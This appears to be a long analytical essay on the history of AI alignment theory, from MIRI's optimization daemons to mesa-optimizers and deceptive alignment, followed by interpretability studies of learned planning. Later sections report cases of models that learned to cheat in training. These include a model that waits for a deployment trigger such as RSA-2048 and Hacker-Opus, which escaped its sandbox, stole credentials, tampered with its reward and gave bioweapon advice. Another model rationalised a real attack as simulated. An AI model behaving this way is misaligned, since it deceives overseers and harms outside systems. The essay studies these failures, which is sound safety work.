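Christiano, whose approach Dewey had preferred to MIRI's, connected daemons to machine learning more clearly than MIRI's staff did in this discussion. He wrote that Solomonoff induction and logical induction have reliability problems analogous to those of machine learning, so MIRI would have to solve these problems or formulate induction differently. He thought that Yudkowsky had long understood this, but that people had hardly discussed it because MIRI had so many other problems. He added that the shared problems "may provide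 a good bridge between MIRI's work and mainstream ML".

But he didn't think the connection justified the rest of HRAD. He argued that if the two approaches share some difficulties, that is a good reason to work on those difficulties and not on decision theory, logical uncertainty or the other standard topics.

He mentioned several methods that might work on both sides. Researchers could find ways to look inside opaque hypotheses, or work out what makes a hypothesis fail catastrophically in new situations and exclude hypotheses of that type. They could borrow adversarial training from machine learning, searching for situations where a system misbehaves and training it on them. They could also have a system act only when several models agree.

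The earlier camera example shows how the last method could help. The honest program had about a millionth of the weight of the civilization's program, so ordinary Solomonoff induction gave it almost no influence at the decisive moment. If the predictor instead had to consult every program with at least a ten-millionth of the leading program's weight, and ask a person whenever their predictions differed, the honest program could block the false prediction. But many harmless programs would also meet this standard, so the predictor might have to ask for help very often.

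Dai instead took the problem with Solomonoff induction as a sign that it is probably the wrong ideal, and thought researchers should look for a better one rather than add safeguards. He compared this with causal decision theory, which he preferred to replace with updateless decision theory instead of writing an exception for each case in which it gives bad advice.

This disagreement affects how relevant the theory is to machine learning. Methods for inspecting hypotheses or making them vote could plausibly carry over to neural networks, because a network is also opaque and fits the data. A better ideal of induction would be a success for HRAD, but developers who train networks by gradient descent would still not be using it. So if daemons are a flaw in the ideal, they are a reason to do more theory, but they don't make that theory much more relevant to machine learning.

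Dai also valued HRAD because it might allow researchers to push mainstream AI away from opaque designs. Such designs are hard to compete with safely, since nobody understands how they work and copying what they compute could be dangerous. Developers who follow Christiano's approach would always have to worry about a less scrupulous rival who lets the AI use whatever opaque technique works best. Dai's argument is close to the response Taylor assigns to HRAD, and it depends on something like inner reasoners, because copying an opaque computation is dangerous only if it may contain something harmful.

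Another commenter thought that both approaches could in principle have this effect but were very unlikely to. This commenter understood MIRI to expect that fundamental insights would produce AI that is simply better, as Judea Pearl's work on causal models had improved on what came before. The commenter didn't think MIRI had given very good arguments for this. Dai didn't think the matter was settled in MIRI's favour either, but he thought it was too early to prefer Christiano's approach, because far fewer people had criticized it. He also pointed out that the four technical advisers in Open Philanthropy's review all had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches based on it, so they might share a blind spot.

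### Two defences from late 2018

Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem* presents MIRI's case through a fictional world whose people have worked out how to fly but don't know calculus or Newton's laws. Beth, who stands in for MIRI, explains to the sceptical Alfonso why she is studying how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth and keeps returning to its starting point, instead of designing a rocket to reach the Moon. Although nobody wants to travel by cannonball, she argues that people who can't say how to keep even a cannonball in orbit are too confused about motion in space to aim a rocket at the Moon.

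The cannonball corresponds to results like logical induction, which has no practical use but shows that researchers have understood something. The rocket would miss because its makers lack the right concepts. The story has no counterpart to a daemon, which would be a rocket that acquires a destination of its own. Yudkowsky had written the main article on daemons, but he made this case without them.

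Leaving out downstream daemons weakens the dialogue. Readers asked why people shouldn't just launch some rockets and learn from the ones that miss, and the story has no strong answer. Downstream daemons would provide one, because a reasoner that wants to pass its tests will pass them. Its makers then wouldn't learn from the tests that something is wrong, as they would from a rocket that misses the Moon.

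In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, which several of MIRI's staff helped to write, Nate Soares (2018) says that the research is meant to produce "deconfusion", the ability to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident, rather than solutions that directly tell people how to build aligned AGI. He gives the example of his own confusion about infinity at the age of ten, when he wondered how infinity plus 8 could still be infinity. By twenty he was no longer confused. He was no better a mathematician than the best of 1700, who had been as confused as he was at ten, but he had learned the better concepts that later mathematicians worked out.

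Soares concedes the critics' point about practical use. He writes that machine-learning researchers don't use logical induction or MIRI's decision theory, and aren't supposed to. Logical induction excited him because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical facts.

But this defence needs a reason why confusion is dangerous, and Soares's reason involves daemons. Like Yudkowsky, he uses human evolution to argue that people could build AGI without understanding optimization. He fears that they will reach it by gradient descent and then find that it has "internal optimization targets" very different from what they trained it for. He says there are various reasons not to expect that training a system to optimize for X will produce one that internally optimizes for X, but that he can't say much more without talking nonsense. He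 even includes subsystem alignment in a list of MIRI's past conceptual progress.

Daemons are the update's main example of what could go wrong if people build AGI without understanding it. The example also influenced the new research, one of whose aims was to find an alternative to gradient descent, with new foundations for optimization that would be transparent from the start. One of the problems Soares offers potential recruits is whether there is a loophole-free way to put an upper limit on the amount of optimization inside an optimizer. A good answer would help with Yudkowsky's first condition for safety, that people know there is too little optimization pressure to create a daemon.

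Outsiders could hardly judge whether the new research was succeeding, because MIRI had decided to keep most of its results private by default. Soares acknowledges that the evidence of progress was mostly abstract argument, with only weak support from demonstrations. This offered little reassurance to people who already doubted that the theory was relevant. He also writes that if deep learning were already on the brink of AGI, most of the potential value of MIRI's work would come from applying it directly to deep-learning systems. The critics had asked about this situation, but he doesn't explain how the work would apply.

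### How much weight daemons carried

If somebody had proved in 2017 that training never produces inner reasoners, Taylor's argument would have failed. The basic case that Soares endorsed and the dialogue about rockets would have needed almost no change. The 2018 update would have kept its account of deconfusion but lost its best illustration of the danger. By this test, daemons were essential to one of MIRI's public defences, useful in another, and unnecessary in the rest.

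The dates also suggest that daemons weren't the original reason for HRAD. Soares and Fallenstein published their agenda in 2014, and by its own account MIRI turned towards subsystem alignment only in 2017. Its researchers may have had the idea earlier, as Christiano thought Yudkowsky had, but they didn't use it in 2014 to explain why the theory would matter.

Later recollections mostly agree with the public record. *What just happened?*, a 2026 retrospective by a former OpenAI researcher, describes MIRI's work as deconfusion and recalls Yudkowsky's repeated advice not to draw direct links between that work and its applications. The researcher's understanding is that MIRI thought aligning prosaic AI was probably infeasible, and used this to justify trying to build AGI itself, based on its own theory. Daemons would have been a natural reason for such pessimism. But this is one person's account,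 written about eight years later, and MIRI's public replies to Dewey contain no such plan. The public debate left some readers unsure what MIRI's case was. *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, a 2020 summary, says it isn't clear what the two sides disagree about, so it sets out several possible cases for HRAD, each with its own objections.

MIRI therefore relied least on the argument from daemons, which addressed the relevance critique more directly than its other arguments did. The general case for understanding doesn't explain why a system shaped by gradient descent would do the kind of reasoning that HRAD studies. Daemons offer an explanation, but in 2017 and 2018 it rested on an analogy with evolution and on idealized predictors, with no example from a trained network. Soares may have been right to prefer a case that didn't depend on daemons.

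## From daemons to the 2019 theory of learned optimization

MIRI seldom used daemons to defend its theory of agents, but by late 2018 they belonged to one of the theory's four main topics. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018) organized the research around an agent that is made of parts and is itself a physical part of the world it acts on. *Subsystem Alignment*, which Demski and Garrabrant posted on 6 November 2018, covers the danger that the agent's parts have conflicting goals. Garrabrant also co-authored the June 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, which took up the machine-learning part of the problem.

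### How an agent's parts come into conflict

Demski and Garrabrant begin with a deliberately crude agent that has two subsystems. The first has the goal of forming accurate beliefs, and the second uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the second becomes much more capable than the first, it may deceive the first, so the design is safe only while the two are about equally capable. In the warehouse, a planner that measures its success by the record-keeper's count of departed parcels might tamper with the scanners at the door to raise that count.

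Demski and Garrabrant look for reasons an agent's parts might work against each other, since nobody would set out to build such an agent. One reason is that agents divide tasks into subgoals. An agent that builds houses shouldn't create a subagent that cares only about stairs, because stairs are useful only as parts of houses. But if the subagent cared about everything that makes a house good, it would be a second house-builder, and dividing the task would have achieved nothing.

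The agent could instead give the subagent a pointer, an indirect reference to the main goal. It is then hard to ask for stairs without asking the subagent to convince the rest of the system that it is building them. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once somebody optimizes for it.

Demski and Garrabrant think both problems might be manageable for parts that people design completely or that an AI creates knowingly. But once a designer has divided a problem as far as they know how, they have to search for a solution by trial and error. If the problem is rich enough and the search is powerful enough, the solution may itself be an optimizer. Misalignment can then arise in two ways, because the search may use the wrong criterion and the optimizer it finds may have a different goal from that criterion. Of the sources of conflict, search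 matters most for the relevance critique because it doesn't require anyone to design an agent.

### Easier goals and good behaviour

An optimizer found by a search must do well on the cases the search checks, or the search would have rejected it. It must also make the problem smaller, since repeating the same search would be pointless. Demski and Garrabrant infer that its goal will tend to resemble a good heuristic, which is easier to pursue than the original goal and usually leads to the same results. For example, a search for something that makes pizza may find an optimizer that enjoys kneading dough and chopping ingredients.

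Hubinger and colleagues, like Dai, explain the saving by limits on computing power. They add that a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. This difficulty makes stand-in goals plausible for any original goal that is hard to connect with everyday actions, but we can't infer from it how far the stand-in will differ from the original in new situations.

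A capable optimizer might also become a downstream daemon, which does well on the original criterion only until training ends. Developers might try to catch it by repeatedly simulating the end of training, so that it could never be sure whether training had really ended. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that this would work well, because machine learning usually aims for good average performance, while a downstream daemon can save its one mistake for the moment when it does the most damage. Telling the system which moments matter most wouldn't help, because the method depends on the system not knowing this.

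### A program that should always print 1

Demski and Garrabrant use a simple problem to show how hard it is to establish trust by testing. A user wants a program that prints ones forever, and a single zero would be a catastrophe. The user can run the program but can't understand its code, as is often the case with a trained network. The problem is to decide how many ones the user has to see before being sure that the program will never print a zero.

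Some programs that are L bits long never print a zero. For a program p that does, let W_p be the position of its first zero. There are finitely many programs of this length, so W_p has a maximum. Demski and Garrabrant call this maximum BB(L), after the Busy Beaver function, which concerns how long a program of a given size can run before it stops. Any program of length L that has printed BB(L) ones will never print a zero.

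Unfortunately, BB(L) grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. Suppose the rule is that 2^L tests are enough. An untrustworthy program can calculate 2^L itself, print that many ones to pass every test, and then fail by printing a zero. For L = 1,000,000, it needs only 20 bits to store L, plus short instructions for calculating powers and counting, and meaningless comments can fill the rest of the million bits. The same trick works against any other computable rule once L is large enough, because the instructions for calculating the rule have a fixed length and L takes only about log₂ L bits to write down.

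Taking an average doesn't solve the problem. There are 2^L programs of length L, so even if all the others were easy to judge, the one with the longest wait would bring the average up to

BB(L) / 2^L.

This also grows faster than any computable function. If some computable function stayed above it, multiplying that function by 2^L would give a computable upper bound on BB(L), which is impossible. But the average is large because of a single program, which a random choice would almost certainly miss. Worry is justified only if there is some reason to think that the search favours programs that wait. Downstream daemons would provide one, because they do well in training and have a motive to wait.

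Limiting a program's running time for each output would not stop an optimizer from taking the time it needs to plan its betrayal, because a program can spread a long calculation over many outputs with only slightly more code. It does one step of the calculation each time it prints a one, and prints a zero only when the calculation ends. Each output comes quickly, but the whole calculation takes just as long.

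Unlike these programs, many neural networks have no memory, so they can't count their own outputs. Such a network also has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle someone could test them all. In practice, there are usually too many. If each input has 300 bits, there are about 2 × 10^90 possible inputs, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and the network might misbehave on only one.

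Hubinger and colleagues credit Christiano with an example of what such an input might be. RSA-2048 is a very large number, the product of two primes that nobody had the computing power to find. A model that saw the two primes could check them with one multiplication and conclude that it was probably no longer in training. The testers couldn't include this case in the training data without first finding the primes.

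The example is therefore a good argument against relying on tests alone. But the testers in it can't read the code, so it is at least as good an argument for learning to read trained networks as for a theory of agents.

### Objections from readers

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on *Subsystem Alignment* that the discussion of conflicting subagents seems to assume they have long-term goals. Shah treats writing a post as a subgoal and rarely thinks about its wider purpose while writing, but still doesn't check every word or compress each sentence fully. A subgoal can come with a time limit, a restricted set of actions, or a habit of using only normal strategies. This convincingly answers the story about stairs, since whoever creates the subagent can include such limits. It is less convincing for an optimizer found by a search, because nobody chooses its goal and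 it will have limits only if they help it score well or happen to come with the solution.

The commenter nostalgebraist raised a more practical objection. Engineers already deal with components whose objectives don't quite match what they want, and they can usually limit the damage. One of nostalgebraist's own models at work only chose which of several items to show to a user. Replacing it with a superhuman AGI couldn't do much harm as long as the AGI could still only make that choice. David Manheim replied that the real difficulty is that one can't give a subsystem the full objective, however smart or dumb the subsystem is. This seems to miss the point, because nostalgebraist was asking how much harm the mismatch could do.

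A better reply is that the safety of a narrow output depends on what people use it for. In Christiano's argument about Solomonoff induction, the hostile civilization could do harm through predictions alone. It is also hard to see how an AI that runs a warehouse or carries out a pivotal act could have an output as limited as the one nostalgebraist describes.

Another reader asked how a subsystem that forms beliefs could be too strong. Garrabrant answered that it might make its map of the world slightly less accurate in a way that tricked the rest of the agent into giving it more control, and then use that control to make the world more predictable, for instance by destroying anything surprising. But he called this "pretty unrealistic". He thought a system was much more likely to go off in a random direction than to have a part that gained too much power and kept pursuing exactly what its programmers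 had specified. He thought people would need to understand a lot more before they could fail in that second way.

He no longer predicted the two-part agent, but he kept the argument about search. A system that goes off in a random direction is close to what Taylor predicted in 2017, that opaque subsystems would have more or less random goals.

### New terms for daemons

The current text of *Subsystem Alignment* does not reliably show its 2018 wording. The version on MIRI's website uses the terms "base optimizer" and "mesa-optimizer" and cites the June 2019 paper, so it must have changed after publication. According to MIRI's reference list for *Embedded Agency*, the authors substantially updated every version in August 2020, and had previously cited the 2019 paper as a draft called "The Inner Alignment Problem". The idea was there from the beginning, since Garrabrant's comment in the original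 discussion describes how a search for strategies might find optimizers. But the abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2019) presents "mesa-optimization" as a new word, so it would be rash to credit the original post with the term.

Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer and the criterion it uses the base objective. If training produces a model that is itself an optimizer, which they define as something that searches internally, they call the model a mesa-optimizer and its goal the mesa-objective. Inner alignment is a match between the mesa-objective and the base objective.

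A mesa-optimizer is *robustly aligned* if its goal agrees with the base objective in new situations too, and *pseudo-aligned* if it agrees only on the training data. Suppose a model learns to navigate mazes and gets a reward for reaching a door, and all the doors in training are red. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, a robustly aligned model heads for a door, while a pseudo-aligned one may head competently for something red.

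Hubinger and colleagues distinguish several ways this can happen. One cleaning robot wants to sweep dusty floors, so it may scatter the dust again to have more to sweep. Another wants dust inside its vacuum cleaner, so it may vacuum the soil from a potted plant to get more. These correspond to Christiano's upstream and downstream daemons, because sweeping leads to clean floors and cleaning floors leads to a full vacuum cleaner. A third robot wants as little stuff as possible to exist, and cleans because it wrongly believes that this destroys the dirt. It becomes less useful once it learns more about the world, so making a model smarter can also break its good behaviour. This case had no clear counterpart in the earlier discussion of daemons.

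The most worrying kind of pseudo-alignment is *deceptive alignment*, in which a model pursues the base objective only to protect a different goal. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate it with a model that moves around a small grid for two rounds of training and three of deployment. Training rewards the model for reaching corner A, but its goal is to reach corner B in as many rounds as possible. If it goes to B in a training round, the training process changes its goal to A, so it reaches B only once. If it deceptively goes to A in both training rounds, its goal survives and it can go to B in all three deployment rounds.

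For this to happen, the model needs a goal that extends beyond the next change to its weights. It also has to know roughly what training selects for, and to expect the threat of modification to end eventually. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the host, Daniel Filan, questioned the first condition. He asked why gradient descent would produce a model that cares about what happens after its weights change, when it scores the model before changing them. Hubinger answered that a model trained to find red things would probably also care about red things in later rounds once it discovered that those rounds existed, because nothing in training would teach it to ignore them. He called this argument "very hand-wavy", and it is one of the weaker parts of the theory.

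### What changed from the Arbital definition

| | Daemon (Yudkowsky) | Mesa-optimizer (Hubinger and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an optimizer | No definition | A system that searches internally using an objective represented inside it |
| Where it comes from | Heavy optimization of any system, including an AGI's own subprograms | Any search over algorithms, but mainly ordinary training |
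| Where it is | Sometimes a part of an AI that takes over the rest | The whole trained model |
| What it wants | Mainly a concern if its goal differs from the original one | Separate terms for goals that match and goals that don't |
| Why it appears | Enough optimization pressure | Diverse tasks, a preference for simple models, memory and other features of training |

Hubinger and colleagues wanted to replace the term "optimization daemon" because they found the framework around it potentially misleading. The term came from discussions of humans and evolution, so it had human connotations. They used "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". A meta-optimizer, such as a system that tunes gradient descent, is one level above the training process, and a mesa-optimizer is one level below. (The paper translates the Greek as "below", and the later forum version translates it as "within".) They also warn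 that a mesa-optimizer is not a subagent that emerges inside a network. This makes the idea less strange, because training finds a network that itself works by searching, and nothing has to take over the network from within.

People had mostly used "daemon" for optimizers with bad goals, and the new term, "mesa-optimizer", hasn't completely prevented the same confusion. Strictly speaking, a mesa-optimizer can have exactly the goal its trainers wanted, but *Institutional AI* (2026) describes mesa-optimization as models pursuing objectives that diverge from their training goals.

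The more substantial change is in the explanation of why these optimizers appear. Yudkowsky's article gives the impression that strong enough pressure will eventually produce one. Hubinger and colleagues point out that under this pressure, training can either work out good reflexes in advance or produce a model that searches for good actions when it needs them. For tic-tac-toe, a few simple rules are enough, so the model doesn't need to search.

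They illustrate the choice with a toy model. Suppose a task has N different situations, each of which requires a completely different policy. Let P be the total amount of optimization that training can do, and let x be the amount that the model does for itself in each situation. It costs training f(x) to produce a model that can do this much, and training divides whatever is left among the N situations. The best x is the one that maximizes

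(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Suppose P = 1,000 and f(x) = x². With 10 situations, the best choice is x = 5, which gives 975/10 + 5 = 102.5 per situation. A model with no search would get 100, so search adds little. With 40 situations, the best choice is x = 20, which gives 600/40 + 20 = 35, compared with 25 without search. Search becomes more valuable as the number of situations grows because the same search works in all of them, while each reflex works in only one kind.

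In this model, the best x doesn't depend on P, provided that P is large enough to cover the search. Extra training only improves the reflexes. If real training works anything like this, optimization pressure alone predicts daemons poorly, and the variety of the tasks matters more. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes many questionable simplifications, but it gives people something more specific to dispute than the Arbital article did.

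They also expect a preference for simple models to favour mesa-optimizers. For example, a program that can solve any maze takes up less space than a list of every turn in a long one. A penalty on computing time should have the opposite effect, and they restate Christiano's question about the smallest circuit as a conjecture of this kind. But the same penalty may favour stand-in goals, which take less computation to pursue, so it could make mesa-optimizers rarer but the remaining ones worse.

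### Is the definition too narrow?

Defining optimizers by internal search lets us ask how likely training is to produce one, but it may leave out systems that are just as dangerous. Filan suggested in the AXRP interview that a definition based on behaviour might be easier to use, since gradient descent mostly selects for behaviour. Hubinger replied that behaviour in training can't settle the important question of which goal a model has learned. Suppose a model learns to solve small mazes that always have a green arrow at the end. One model may want to reach the end and another may want to reach the arrow, and they behave identically until somebody puts the arrow in the middle of a larger maze. Which model we get depends on the internal mechanisms that training favours, so Hubinger wanted a definition that describes those mechanisms.

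This is a good reason to study internal search, but not to treat it as the only source of danger. Hubinger illustrated the difference with OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level. It seemed to be trying to win, but he guessed that it was mostly a collection of heuristics with no very coherent internal goal. If a much more capable system of this kind seemed to be trying to gain power, learning that it did little searching would hardly be reassuring.

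Critics of the paper have similarly argued that we can often predict what a system will do by treating it as if it had a goal, whether or not it is running a search. We do this when we say that a tree is trying to get sunlight. Conversely, a model with an explicit goal may behave unpredictably in a new environment because its picture of the world no longer fits. The defence is that if we know the mechanism, we at least know where to expect such failures. This seems right, but it only helps if we can identify the mechanism, which can be difficult even in a hand-written program.

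Filan's example of such a program shows that an objective can be represented inside a system and still be easy to misread. A careless programmer writes code to find a route through a maze, labels the path's length "utility", and passes it to a function labelled "maximizer" that actually finds the minimum. The program therefore looks for the shortest path, although its labels suggest that it looks for the longest. Hubinger said that its real objective was the opposite of the labelled one, and that someone who could read only the labels would get it wrong.

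"Risks from Learned Optimization" concedes that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for the coherent goals that worry its authors. Hubinger went further in the interview, saying that mesa-optimizers might not include all the models he and his co-authors were concerned about. He called the assumption of a really coherent objective "certainly a limitation of our analysis". The definition is therefore probably too narrow for deciding whether a system is safe. It suits the debate about HRAD better, because a theory of ideal agents is most useful for systems that do compare options against a goal.

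### Whether the new theory needed agent theory

Taylor had cited inner reasoners as a reason to understand good reasoning and build AI on that basis. Hubinger and colleagues draw no such conclusion. They say that if mesa-optimizers are very unlikely, there is no inner alignment problem to solve. If mesa-optimizers are likely but preventable, it may be best to design systems that don't produce them. If they are likely and hard to prevent, people will need to solve both inner and outer alignment. Most of the methods the paper discusses, such as adversarial training, tools for interpreting networks, and limits on the variety of tasks, come from machine learning.

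HRAD's own topics play a small part in the paper. Hubinger and colleagues analyse the grid example using a puzzle from decision theory about a driver who can't remember which exit they have reached. They conclude that a model that couldn't tell training from deployment might still do best by randomly going to corner B some of the time. This applies decision theory to a trained system, though an imaginary one, and the rest of the paper doesn't depend on it.

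The paper also points out a limit on what agent theory can achieve. Some of MIRI's earlier work had looked for a goal that would lead an ideal agent to accept correction from its programmers. Even if somebody found such a goal and used it as the base objective, training could still produce a mesa-optimizer with a different goal that resisted correction. Here the idea of daemons supports the relevance critique, because the theory would describe a different agent from the one gradient descent built.

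The paper does need more theory in one place, the verification of neural networks. Verification software mostly checks how a network's outputs change with its inputs. Hubinger and colleagues would like to check whether a network is carrying out dangerous optimization, but they note that nobody has a formal specification of optimization to check against. Agent theory might help by defining precisely what makes something an optimizer, which is a much narrower task than explaining how an ideal agent should reason and decide.

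## Evidence on whether training produces inner reasoners with other goals

Taylor's argument depended on reasoners inside trained networks, but in 2017 she had no example of one. Behaviour alone rarely reveals one, so researchers have since learned to examine a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. One tool is the probe, a simple formula fitted to predict some fact from the activations, such as the move a chess network would select two turns later. If a probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and see how the output changes.

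### Look-ahead in chess

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for planning inside Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine built on a neural network. Like AlphaGo, Leela normally combines a network with a tree search that programmers wrote. Jenner and colleagues studied only the policy network, which takes one position as input and gives each legal move a probability. Without the search, this network still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

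They chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version doesn't, since reflexes are less likely to solve these. Each puzzle has a single winning line of at least three moves: the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. For each puzzle, they found a slightly altered board, for instance with a piece added or removed, that greatly affected the strong network's choice of move but had little effect on the weak one's. Then they ran the strong network on the real position, but overwrote its activations for one square with those from the altered board.

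Overwriting the square where the third move would land did unusual damage. At one layer it lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average. If the network had given that move a probability of 50%, this would bring it down to

1 / (1 + e^1.88) ≈ 13%.

The altered square and the first move's landing square also matter, as expected. Among the other 61 squares, even the most important one in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would leave the probability at about 37%. A probe also identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a copy of the network with random weights.

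This is good evidence that the network looks ahead along one line of play. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether it compares several lines, as a search would. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network does consider alternatives, and that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this depends heavily on the position.

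Chess is a favourable place to look for planning. Leela's policy network also learned by imitating the move choices of a tree search. The network received only these choices from the search, so nobody programmed its look-ahead, but its examples came from a program that looks ahead.

The look-ahead doesn't always decide the move, either. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network's middle layers find the winning move and its last layers replace it with another. When they repeated the earlier tests on these puzzles, the look-ahead worked normally. Most of the solutions involve giving up a piece, and the late layers increasingly favour safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the activations away from this preference, the network found the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles. Taylor's argument assumes that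 a good reasoner inside a system will determine what the system does, but in Leela the reasoning is one of several influences, and a learned preference for safe play can override it.

### A planner that nobody programmed

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined an agent that learned to play Sokoban by trial and error, with no search to imitate. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Planning helps because one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent's programmers gave it neither a search procedure nor an explicit model of the game. But they did give it a network that repeats its computation three times before each move and whose activations form a grid of the same shape as the level, which probably made planning easier to learn.

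Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would represent a plan as arrows on squares. One kind of arrow records the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square, and the other records the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Probes could read both kinds from the activations at that square. Together, the arrows usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes seem to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent drops a promising route if it turns out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves before starting, the extra computation improved its plans.

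To test whether the agent acts on these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They then edited the agent's activations so that its plan avoided the short route and began along the long one. When the choice was about the agent's own path, it took the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on which layer they edited, compared with 28% to 34% after random edits of similar size. When the choice was about a box's path, the figures were 56% to 81%, compared with 4% to 32% after random edits.

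This comes close to what Hubinger and colleagues meant by an optimizer. The agent builds candidate routes, appears to reject bad ones and acts on what remains. The evidence that it evaluates routes comes mostly from looking at examples, so it is weaker than the evidence that it follows them. The probes found plans but did not find a goal that the agent uses to score them. The natural guess is that the agent is trying to solve the level, as its trainers wanted, and it would then be a harmless daemon. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

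### How far ahead language models plan

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but it can still, in a sense, plan a later word. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, propose a strict test for this. The model must contain a representation of the later word that causes it to write that word, and the same representation must shape the words in between so that the later word fits.

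Hanna and Ameisen's simplest case is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To produce "an" rather than "a", a model has to select the noun first. They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. The two smallest always produced "a", while the largest usually got "an" right. They then found components of the activations that represent the planned noun. Switching these off made the correct "an" less likely, and making them five times stronger corrected many errors.

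Writing a rhyming couplet requires planning further ahead. According to Hanna and Ameisen, an earlier study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku found that after a first line ending in "grab it", the model had a representation of "rabbit" that controlled both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. The Qwen-3 models represented the required sound in advance, but largely didn't plan the words leading up to it. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the representation of a rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, but the new second line didn't prepare for that rhyme any better than the old one had.

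*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows how easily a probe can mislead here. In the larger Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, probes could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the second lines took the new rhyme. In every other model, including one with 70 billion weights, the replacement had almost no effect. When those models produced the rhyme, they used the last word of the first line rather than the information at the line break.

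The planning described above falls far short of the human-level planning in Taylor's first premise. The models in these two studies were also much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, and Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with model size, so the results don't set a reliable upper limit on how much language models can plan. They do show that a language model can be fluent with little internal planning.

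### Habits, goals and roles

None of these planners had a goal that its trainers would object to. The best-known early case of a wrong goal is from 2022, when Langosco and colleagues studied an agent that had learned the video game CoinRun. It earned its reward by reaching a coin, which in training was always at the far end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. This resembles Hubinger's maze with the green arrow, but it doesn't show that the agent had the goal of reaching the end, because a habit of running to the right would produce the same behavior.

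Suppose the warehouse network learns to scan empty boxes because each scan counts as a parcel. It may have learned only a habit, in which case it will scan empty boxes wherever the situation resembles training and do nothing cleverer. If it has instead acquired the goal of a high count, it may find new ways to raise the count, such as breaking into the computer that stores it. A language model in the same job has also read about crooked managers, and rewarding it for fraud may lead it to play one, so that it also lies to customers and steals from the till. These three explanations predict different behaviour in new situations, and only the second, in which the network has a goal of its own, would make it a daemon of the worrying kind.

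The best-known evidence of behaviour that spreads like this is a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, language models in that study that learned to cheat in the company's real coding tasks went on to behave badly in other ways. Researchers had already seen a similar spread in models that learned to write insecure code. OpenAI's *Beneficial RL* concludes that narrow training of this kind "selects for harmful model personas". This fits the explanation from roles, because a model playing a villain would have reason to misbehave even where there is no score to win, while a model that only sought a high score would not.

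By contrast, a later experiment produced a model that did far worse things than it had practised. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Anthropic model on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew to be open to cheating. In simulated tests of its hacking skills, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' computers to get an answer key. In one simulation it did this even after describing the target as real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The version of the model they started from never made an unauthorized attack.

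Hacker-Opus put together long series of harmful steps in pursuit of a score, and its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader, so habit doesn't explain its misbehavior well. General malice doesn't explain it either, since the model appeared aligned where there was no clear grader or no way to gain by misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond the task at hand.

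The developers did not want the model to aim for a high score on the current task, but that goal is very close to what training measured. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, this is mostly a failure of outer alignment, because the environments rewarded cheating. Hacker-Opus seems to have come fairly close to having reward as its goal, although people on both sides of the debate about daemons had doubted that training a system to maximize reward would have this result.

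It also seems to have lacked one condition for deceptive alignment, a concern with what happens after its weights change. Its developers had still made it dangerous, and Qi and colleagues warn that ordinary behavioural tests showed little sign of a problem.

### Pleasing a grader or switching character

*RL creates split personas* (Betley, 2026) offers a competing account of models like Hacker-Opus. It suggests that reinforcement learning teaches a model to adopt, in each context, the character and beliefs most likely to earn reward there. When a task rewards cheating, training pushes the model towards cheating in general and towards cheating in similar situations. Training on other tasks cancels most of the general push, but part of the specific one remains. The model can then behave impeccably in a conversation about ethics and very badly in a difficult programming task.

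Betley's most striking example comes from Anthropic's report on real hacking incidents. Claude Mythos 5 noted that publishing a certain software package would be an unacceptable attack if it was on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation because it didn't recognize the authorities that certified its connections, although they were genuine. Betley suggests this happened because some training tasks may reward a model for breaking into real systems and never penalize it. In such tasks, concluding "this is real, so I must stop" would never increase the model's reward, while concluding that everything is simulated might.

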